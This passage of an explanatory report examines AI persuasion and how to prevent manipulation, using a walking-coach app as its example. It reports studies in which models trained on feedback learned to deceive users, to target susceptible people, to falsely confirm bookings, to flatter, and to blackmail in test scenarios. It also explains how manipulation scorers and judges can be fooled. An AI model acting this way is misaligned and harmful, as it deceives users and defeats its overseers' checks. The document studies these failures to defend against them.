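Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which cues appeared in conversations where people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning others and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

The researchers assigned people at random to a version of the model, but they didn't assign the individual cues at random, so these are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model arguing with somebody who isn't persuaded may appeal to fear in its fourth message because the first three failed. Appeals to fear would then appear mostly in unsuccessful conversations, even if they helped a little. A participant who already distrusts newspapers may prompt the model to attack them too, and may be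 easier to persuade because of that distrust.

So the result doesn't show that guilt appeals fail and are therefore harmless, or that a coach would get more people walking by insulting those who stay at home. Testing either claim would require an experiment that adds or removes one cue at a time.

The study also did not test an AI persuader that disclosed its goal and avoided manipulative cues. Comparing the AI versions with the cards therefore can't separate the effects of conversation, extra information, hidden goals and cues. For instance, people can ask a chatbot, but not a card, about their own savings. The walking coach is closer to the missing version because its user knows its goal.

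### Persuading with facts, some of them false

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that much of its effect comes from something not on the list of eight cues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured the change in participants' views on a 100-point scale against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

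The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

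The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

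The false claims seem to be mainly a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims were linked to more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

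Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses, but the AI systems still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

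People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A coaching app's users are therefore unlikely to catch its mistakes about calories, and the operator won't learn much about its accuracy from their complaints.

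Making 37 claims in 15 minutes may be an unfair way to persuade somebody, even if all of them are true. By Sunstein's test, it may leave too little room for reflection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. A judge looking for guilt, fear and false urgency would miss this. But people who want to learn about a policy may prefer a lot of information, and participants said they learned more from the unrestricted AI system.

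### Opinions, actions and time

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI systems raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that conversations with a larger effect on attitudes also had a larger effect on behaviour. A coach's message that convinces people that walking is good for them could therefore still fail to get them to walk.

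In another test from the 2026 contest with human experts, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over a control conversation, and the AI system raised it by 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI system to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts may explain most of its effect. However, people also rated it higher than the fundraisers on emotional tactics, including making them expect to regret not giving. Some pressure may therefore have been involved, although these ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded.

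The effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation test, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. These results are somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a coaching app that talks to its users every evening.

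### What would a safeguard cost?

If a developer removed every manipulative cue from a coach's messages and changed nothing else, the coach might lose some of its useful persuasive effect. No experiment has measured this loss directly, but several give a rough idea of its size.

In the DeepMind study, the version with only a hidden goal had most of the manipulative version's advantage over the cards in two of the three domains. On policy, the share of people who switched sides was 18 percentage points higher with the manipulative version than with the cards, and 14 points higher with the goal-only version. In finance, the figures were 30 and 27. In health, the manipulative version beat the cards by 9 points, while the goal-only version fell about 6 points behind them.

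This should worry anyone designing a health coach. But a walking coach can draw on years of real evidence and the user's own records, while the model in the experiment had only an imaginary supplement to discuss. However, the less manipulative version still used manipulative cues in 8.8 percent of its policy replies, and removing those as well might make it even less persuasive.

The cost of accuracy can be estimated from the 2025 political study. Its most persuasive combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate. If a fact-checker deleted those and each claim was worth 0.3 points, the loss would be:

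6.6 × 0.3 ≈ 2 points

That is about an eighth of the estimated 15.9-point effect. If the model replaced the false claims with true ones, it might lose nothing. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing different strategies and may not be the effect of adding or deleting a single claim.

Holding the AI system to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points out of about 14. If a developer checks each claim before sending it, and this slows the system and shortens its messages, the shorter messages might therefore reduce persuasion more than the missing falsehoods do. This hardly matters for an evening reminder to walk, because people don't want a long list of facts about walking at that hour.

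Requiring accuracy can make a model much less persuasive when the honest case is weak. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that telling a model to give only accurate information "dramatically reduced" its power to make people believe conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracies. The accuracy requirement is meant to reduce persuasion in such cases. It would also make a useless supplement harder to sell, but a model encouraging a willing user to take a walk would still have plenty of true things to say.

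The evidence suggests that a coach would lose fairly little by giving up manipulation, but that evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from single conversations between a chatbot and a stranger, often about politics. A user who has asked for help with walking needs a prompt at the right time, perhaps every evening for months, rather than a change of opinion. Over that time, a trick that worked at first may stop working or cause resentment.

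The obvious experiment would give two groups the same coach, remove the manipulative cues from one group's messages, and count steps for several months. It would need far more people than the Bloom trial, which had 54. If daily steps vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,000, it would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 300 steps a day. Even an experiment of that size could easily miss the effect if the coach used cues in only about one message in eleven, as the DeepMind model did without instructions to manipulate, because the two groups would receive nearly the same messages.

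## Training an AI persuader: how manipulation is learned and how it can be prevented

Suppose that on evenings when the user hasn't walked, an honest message from the coach gets them to walk 30 percent of the time and a guilt appeal 36 percent. Nobody has measured these figures for a real coach, but a gap of that size is enough to teach a language model to send guilt appeals, even if nobody at the company has thought of using them.

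The operator starts with a model that writes mostly honest messages. Because the model picks its words partly at random, about one message in a hundred is a guilt appeal of a kind common in its training text. The operator sends 10,000 messages, keeps the ones that led to a walk, and trains the model to write more like them. The 100 guilt appeals lead to 36 walks and the 9,900 honest messages lead to 2,970, so guilt appeals make up 1.2 percent of the messages the operator keeps.

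That looks harmless, but the operator repeats the process. If the model learns to write messages in the same proportions as the ones it trains on, each round multiplies the ratio of guilt appeals to honest messages by 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. After *n* rounds the ratio is:

1.2ⁿ / 99

Guilt appeals outnumber honest messages after 26 rounds and make up 99 percent of messages after 50.

Real training is messier than this, and users would probably get used to the guilt. But the same thing can happen when a system is trained on clicks, sales or approving ratings, because none of these measures shows how a message got its result.

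### Training on users' ratings

AI companies have good reasons to train on user ratings, which cost nothing, arrive in huge numbers and show what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can do to a model that starts out well behaved.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then adjusted the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. They did this in four settings:

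- a therapy chatbot whose users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs
- an adviser to people who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time
- a booking assistant whose booking tool failed
- a chatbot that answered political questions

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The adviser stopped mentioning the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Users of the booking assistant couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

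At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people value hearing hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that only a small minority would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them from background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice.

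A small example shows why training would favour this. Suppose sound advice pleases 80 percent of ordinary users but only 30 percent of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible ones. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, the average approval rates are:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
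- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible ones raises them slightly. A company might welcome this result as successful personalisation.

This kind of harm is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't help much either, since the therapy model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same as the original. A walking coach trained on ratings or recorded walks could likewise learn to use guilt only on people who respond to it, and behave well with everyone who tests it.

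Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They improved the model's scores on standard tests, however, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading the user's situation to make the argument work. A developer who searched this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly find stated concern for the user. The reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so it doesn't show that the model believed its own justifications.

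The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how many exist. The models were also small and from 2024, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) learned the same behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

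Real users later helped cause a similar problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

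OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to replies that were supportive but insincere. Its fuller account added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small pre-release test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Willison (2025), who had found the first explanation rather thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

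Compared with a simulation, this is better evidence that the problem can occur in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never published a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The flattery was so heavy that users noticed within days, and a milder version might have lasted longer.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A walking coach could do the same by asking on Sunday whether the user was glad they went out on Tuesday. Their answer would count against a guilt trip they resented, but a user who still believed the invented deadline might well say yes.

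Some researchers think longer-term rewards could make manipulation worse. A system rewarded over months can earn more by changing the user into someone easier to please, which a system with only one message has no time to do. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training became too unstable to show whether this happens.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

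An operator may also train a persuader to beat its competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each subject, and twenty simulated people said what they thought of both and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version the majority picked. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

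The trained models then competed with the originals. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 percent of the contests and its campaign statements won 54.9 percent. Qwen won 57.5 percent on social media and 50.5 percent in sales, which is practically a tie. Another model checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often it found them before and after training with the second method.

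| What the checker looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

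Across both methods, the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stick to the facts. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

The abstract makes the effects sound larger than they are. The 14 percent rise it reports in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The 6.3 percent gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

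Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a bargain very well. Under the first method, its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but its pitches sold no better. It may have learned the style of successful advertising, including the exaggeration, without becoming more persuasive.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. So training on a simulated audience can also make pitches more appealing to real people. El and Zou didn't test whether the misleading claims caused this preference, but very few pitches contained any, so most of the improvement probably came from something else. A developer might be able to keep most of the improvement while removing the false claims.

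### A penalty or a limit

One remedy is to reward the coach for success but also measure how manipulative its messages are, so that the developer can maximise success subject to a limit on manipulation. Suppose a scoring model rates each message from 0 (no manipulation) to 1 (blatant manipulation), and gives the honest message 0.05 and the guilt appeal 0.9.

The developer could subtract a penalty from the reward. If *S* is the chance of a walk, *M* the manipulation score and *w* the weight of the penalty, the coach learns to maximise:

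*S* − *w* × *M*

Alternatively, the developer could set a hard limit and reject every message with a score above 0.1, however well it works.

| | Honest message | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a walk | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Manipulation score | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Reward with a penalty weight of 0.05 | 0.2975 | 0.315 |
| Reward with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.27 |
| Allowed under a limit of 0.1 | Yes | No |

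The guilt appeal wins at a weight of 0.05 and loses at 0.1. The two messages earn the same at about 0.07, which is the difference in success (0.06) divided by the difference in scores (0.85). The developer has to know roughly how well guilt works before choosing a weight, and it works better on some people than others. If guilt gets a user out 45 percent of the time, the guilt appeal earns 0.36 at a weight of 0.1 and easily beats the honest message. A penalty therefore gives less protection to people who are more susceptible to manipulation.

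A limit doesn't have this problem, because it excludes the guilt appeal even if it works every time. But it has to apply to each message separately. Some training methods keep only the average score below a limit, and a coach with an average limit of 0.1 could still make about one message in seventeen a guilt appeal:

(16 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.9) / 17 = 0.1

It would earn the most by sending that one message to the person most likely to give in, much as the therapy chatbot singled out its susceptible users.

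Limits also have drawbacks. A message that scores 0.09 passes and one that scores 0.11 fails, although the scorer can't reliably distinguish them. A limit also doesn't favour a message that scores 0.01 over one that scores 0.09. A developer can address this by combining a limit that rules out the worst messages with a small penalty that favours the lower-scoring ones among the rest. If no message passes, the coach can send the plain reminder or nothing.

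If the developer discards rejected messages during training, the coach never gets a reward for them, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either. The developer can teach it to avoid them by giving them a lower reward than any permitted message. Even then, training only affects what the coach tends to write, so an operator who wants to be sure that no prohibited message reaches users must also check each message before sending it.

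### When the score can be fooled

Penalties and limits both rely on the scorer. Suppose the coach writes, "No worries. I'll keep your place on the route, same as last night and the night before." This is a guilt appeal in friendly words, but the scorer gives it 0.04, and it gets the user out 35 percent of the time.

The disguised guilt appeal stays under the manipulation limit of 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, its reward is 0.346, compared with 0.295 for the honest message. Raising the weight doesn't help, because the scorer rates the disguised appeal as less manipulative than the honest message. At a weight of 1, the disguised appeal's reward is still higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.25.

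A scorer that makes such mistakes only rarely can still be a poor guide for training. Over many rounds, the model writes a huge number of messages, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common. If the scorer mistakenly gives a high score to one guilt appeal in a thousand, the coach will learn to write that kind. The AI judge in Google DeepMind's study was unreliable on difficult replies, which leaves a lot of room for training to reinforce its mistakes.

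Williams and colleagues tested four ways of using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In one, the model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers excluded everything above 2. In another, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. It still didn't tell them that the booking tool had failed, and the filter didn't flag this. A customer who is falsely told that a flight is booked will find out by the time they get to the airport, but one who decides not to travel may never learn of the failure.

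In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Even a fairly good filter can therefore leave enough bad examples for a model to learn from.

Developers can make the scorer harder to exploit by using several different scorers and keeping one out of training. If the coach's messages score higher and higher on the training scorer but not on the reserved one, the coach has probably learned to exploit the training scorer. People can also check surprisingly effective messages for manipulation. These measures don't remove the underlying incentive, because training still rewards manipulation that goes undetected.

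### Giving no credit for a changed mind

Another approach is to avoid rewarding manipulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding a system only for success it reaches by permitted routes. They call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

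Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent has done. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

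For the walking coach, the delicate part could be how guilty the user feels. Ordinary training rewards a message *a* according to the chance of a walk given the message and the guilt *G*(*a*) that it causes:

*S*(*a*, *G*(*a*))

The new objective replaces that guilt with the guilt the user would have felt if the coach had done something harmless by default, such as sending nothing:

*S*(*a*, *G*(nothing))

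The guilt appeal also reminds the user of the walk, so it would have some effect even on someone it didn't make feel guilty. Suppose it would get that person to walk 28 percent of the time. The coach then gets credit for 28 percent instead of 36 when it uses the guilt appeal, but still gets the full 30 percent for the honest message, so the honest message scores higher. Nobody has to rate either message for manipulation, so the coach has no manipulation score to fool.

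Working out the 28 percent is difficult because the coach can't send a user the guilt appeal and also observe what they would have done without the guilt. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't establish these quantities without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. The developer would need a simulation of how users think and a way to observe or infer their feelings. If the simulation is wrong, the coach could learn to exploit its errors, as it could with a faulty scorer.

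Choosing what to treat as delicate is also hard, because honest persuasion changes beliefs too. "Rain is likely from nine" works because the user now believes it will rain. If the objective gave no credit for any change in belief, the coach would have no incentive to tell the user anything. The developer would have to separate beliefs that the coach may change with true information from those it may not touch, and so would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

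The objective also doesn't stop a system from using a situation it didn't create. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Likewise, a coach with no incentive to make users feel guilty could still have an incentive to use the guilt someone already feels about their weight.

Finally, a system can change people without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

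In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalise a recommender for changing people's tastes. They train a model on people's past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their tastes, then compare the predicted tastes with "safe" ones, such as those people would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The penalty is the difference between how much people enjoy what they choose with their new tastes and how much they would have enjoyed the same things with their safe tastes. If a video scores 0.9 under someone's new tastes and 0.3 under their safe tastes, the penalty is 0.6.

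In their simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point. It scored 35 percent worse on their measure than a recommender that accounted only for the next choice, which scored 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe changes will be complete, so their method is deliberately cautious and will also penalize some harmless changes. This could defeat the purpose of a walking coach. If someone dreads the evening walk in March and looks forward to it in June, their tastes have changed greatly, in a way that wouldn't have happened without the coach. They may have asked for that change, but the penalty would train the coach to keep them reluctant to walk.

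The user could add to the list of safe changes by saying at the start, "I'd like to enjoy this." The coach would then not be penalized for making walks more enjoyable, but it would still be penalized for making the user anxious about missing one. It would still need a way to tell from step counts and short replies which of the two was happening.

### Rules written in words

Developers also train models on written descriptions of what they should and shouldn't do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows Claude to influence people through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. The constitution treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing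 them, or would expect them to be upset on finding out. This is close to the condition that a user should still accept a nudge after hearing how it works.

The constitution also limits what operators can ask for. They can restrict Claude's topics or give it another name, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. The constitution's general rules on honesty would rule out a false deadline even if an operator argued that it served the user's interest by getting them to take a walk.

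The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. A separate rule forbids sycophancy. The steering rule fits the walking coach less well, because the coach is pursuing a goal the user asked for help with. The invented deadline would instead break the honesty rules.

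Such rules are more flexible than a score. Under "accurate and relevant," the coach can say that a friend waited in the cold only if it really happened. But developers have to turn the rules into examples or rewards before they can train a model with them, and the resulting model may follow the rules only in situations like the ones it trained on.

### Does the training carry over?

Anthropic's researchers have tested this with dilemmas rather than persuasion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where the AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

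The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its behaviour in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced the same improvement. These conversations were less like the test, because the user had to decide what to do and Claude had no tools to act with. They used about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The step that mattered most in preparing the data was having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution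 and rewrite its answer to fit. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, though none of the stories was written to target blackmail. In a test with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

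For a walking coach, this suggests training the model on explanations, across many settings, of why an invented deadline wrongs the user, instead of on thousands of reminders with the deadlines removed. Nobody has yet tested whether that would work for guilt appeals and false urgency. A model may find it harder to recognise "we missed you yesterday" as wrong than blackmail, because it is less dramatic and people say such things all the time.

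Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model had partly stopped acting as the character it learned in safety training and reverted to acting like the AI systems in fiction from its training data. Operators routinely give their products other names and personalities, as Bloom's researchers did with Beebo, so a model's good behaviour under its own name may not reliably predict how it will behave as a coach.

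Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experiment, but it is seven months newer and comes from a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 in their experiments, which are now old models.

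The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on examples like the test, barely carried over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Their more successful methods show that better results are possible, but Lindsey's judgement suggests that developers can't yet count on getting them.

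*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results on deception and sycophancy, two faults that matter for persuasion. AI agents searched for ways to train ten faults, including these two, out of a model. The best methods also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

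However, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether these improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encourages that. An operator would be encouraging it by buying a well-behaved model and training it further on recorded walks, in a way that gives a slightly higher reward for guilt. The operator would need to change the reward and then test the coach again under its new name, including with the users most likely to give in.

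## Checks on messages, product design and user control

Even a well-trained coach will sometimes write a message it shouldn't send, so the operator also has to check each draft. Suppose it is a quarter past eight again and the phone has recorded no walk.

### One message, from goal to phone

The operator's software could take seven steps:

1. **Stop requests.** If the user has typed "stop" or switched reminders off, the coach sends nothing.
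2. **Goal.** The software reads the goal the user recorded, such as "walk every evening", and its expiry date, perhaps 30 days after the user last confirmed it. Once that date has passed, the coach may only ask whether the user still wants to walk.
3. **Frequency.** If the user agreed to two messages an evening and has already had two, the coach waits until tomorrow.
4. **Draft.** The language model writes a message.
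5. **Claims.** A second program lists every claim in the draft about time, scarcity or other people and looks each one up in the app's records or another data source, such as a weather service. A claim with no matching record blocks the draft.
6. **Judge.** Another language model checks the draft for manipulative cues such as guilt and false urgency.
7. **Sending.** The software looks for a stop request again, because the user may have typed one while the checks were running. It then adds a reason ("You asked for a reminder on evenings without a walk") and an off switch.

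The first three steps need no AI and cost almost nothing. A fixed rule should handle the word "stop", since a language model might treat it as the start of a discussion. A model has to help with messages like "ugh, enough", which a fixed list of words would miss. If it's unclear whether the user wants to stop, the coach should stop.

The five messages from the opening example would fare like this:

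| Message | Claims check | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reminder | The plan says seven, and the log shows no walk | No cue | Sent |
| Offer to plan tomorrow | Nothing to look up | No cue | Sent |
| Invented deadline | No rule resets the plan at nine | False urgency | Blocked |
| Guilt appeal | "Again" matches the log | Guilt | Blocked by the judge alone |
| False claim about other users | No data on other users | Pressure to conform | Blocked |

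The wording of a reminder can affect whether it is true. "You haven't walked today" might be false, because the user may have walked without their phone. "I don't see a walk recorded yet" would still be true in that case.

The claims check can miss what a message only implies. "There's still time to save your plan" implies that the plan is in danger but mentions no hour or rule. The program has to list implied claims as well, which is harder than matching a time against a database. A true claim about other users would also pass this check, and the judge would then have to decide whether it was information or pressure.

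The guilt appeal is the most worrying case because only one step stands in its way.

### How much a judge misses

Suppose the coach writes 10,000 drafts and 880 of them are manipulative. That is the rate that Akbulut and colleagues found in policy conversations when their model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Suppose also that the judge catches 90 percent of the manipulative drafts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

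- manipulative drafts caught: 0.9 × 880 = 792
- honest drafts flagged by mistake: 0.05 × 9,120 = 456
- total flagged: 792 + 456 = 1,248
- manipulative drafts that get through: 880 − 792 = 88

More than a third of the flags are mistakes, and about one in a hundred messages sent is still manipulative. Someone who gets one message every evening would receive three or four manipulative ones a year.

False alarms do little harm here because the coach can replace a blocked draft with a fixed, plain reminder, so the operator can use a stricter judge. If that judge caught 99 percent of the manipulative drafts and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the honest ones, only about 9 manipulative drafts would get through. The coach would also replace 2,736 honest messages with slightly duller reminders.

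It would be a mistake to let the model keep rewriting until something passes. Suppose it keeps writing guilt appeals to one user, and each has a 10 percent chance of slipping past the judge. The chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Even a single rewrite raises the chance from 10 to 19 percent, so the safest response to a blocked draft is the plain reminder.

Real judges may do worse than the one in this example. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine models for AI Watchdog, their tool that warns people during a chat, using replies scripted to contain dark patterns at set points. The best model agreed with the script 92 percent of the time. In the experiment itself, agreement fell to about 80 percent. The judge caught about 87 percent of the scripted dark patterns, but it also flagged about a quarter of the other replies. Some of these disagreements arose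 because the chatbot didn't always produce the dark pattern that the script called for. At those rates, the judge would flag about 3,000 of the coach's 10,000 drafts, and about a quarter of those flags would be correct.

Those dark patterns were fairly blatant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a test on a subtler chatbot, in which two researchers and a language model labelled the same 100 replies. The paper measures agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the two researchers ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, while agreement between the model and the researchers ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. If two careful readers disagree this often, there is no settled list of 880 manipulative drafts for the judge to find, and a "90 percent catch rate" depends on whose list the operator uses.

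The researchers stopped using that judge and had the chatbot write down its plan before each reply, including any manipulative tactic it meant to use. An operator could have its coach write such plans too. But the study's chatbot had instructions to choose its tactics from a list, so its plans named them more explicitly than usual. A coach that had picked up guilt appeals in training might write only that it wanted to be encouraging.

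### Pressure spread over many messages

A judge that reads one message at a time will miss pressure that comes from the pattern across messages. Suppose the coach mentions the weather only on evenings when rain is coming. Every forecast is accurate, but after a month the user believes that putting off a walk nearly always means getting wet, because the coach didn't mention the weather on the twenty dry evenings. Or suppose the coach writes three cheerful sentences after every walk and "Noted." after every missed one.

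The operator can catch the first trick by counting, without an AI judge. If the coach mentioned the forecast on nine of ten wet evenings and none of the twenty dry ones, something is wrong. Coldness after missed walks is harder to count. An AI judge could compare the messages sent after walks with those sent after missed walks, but most people would expect some congratulations for going out in the rain, so somebody still has to decide how much warmer the first set may be.

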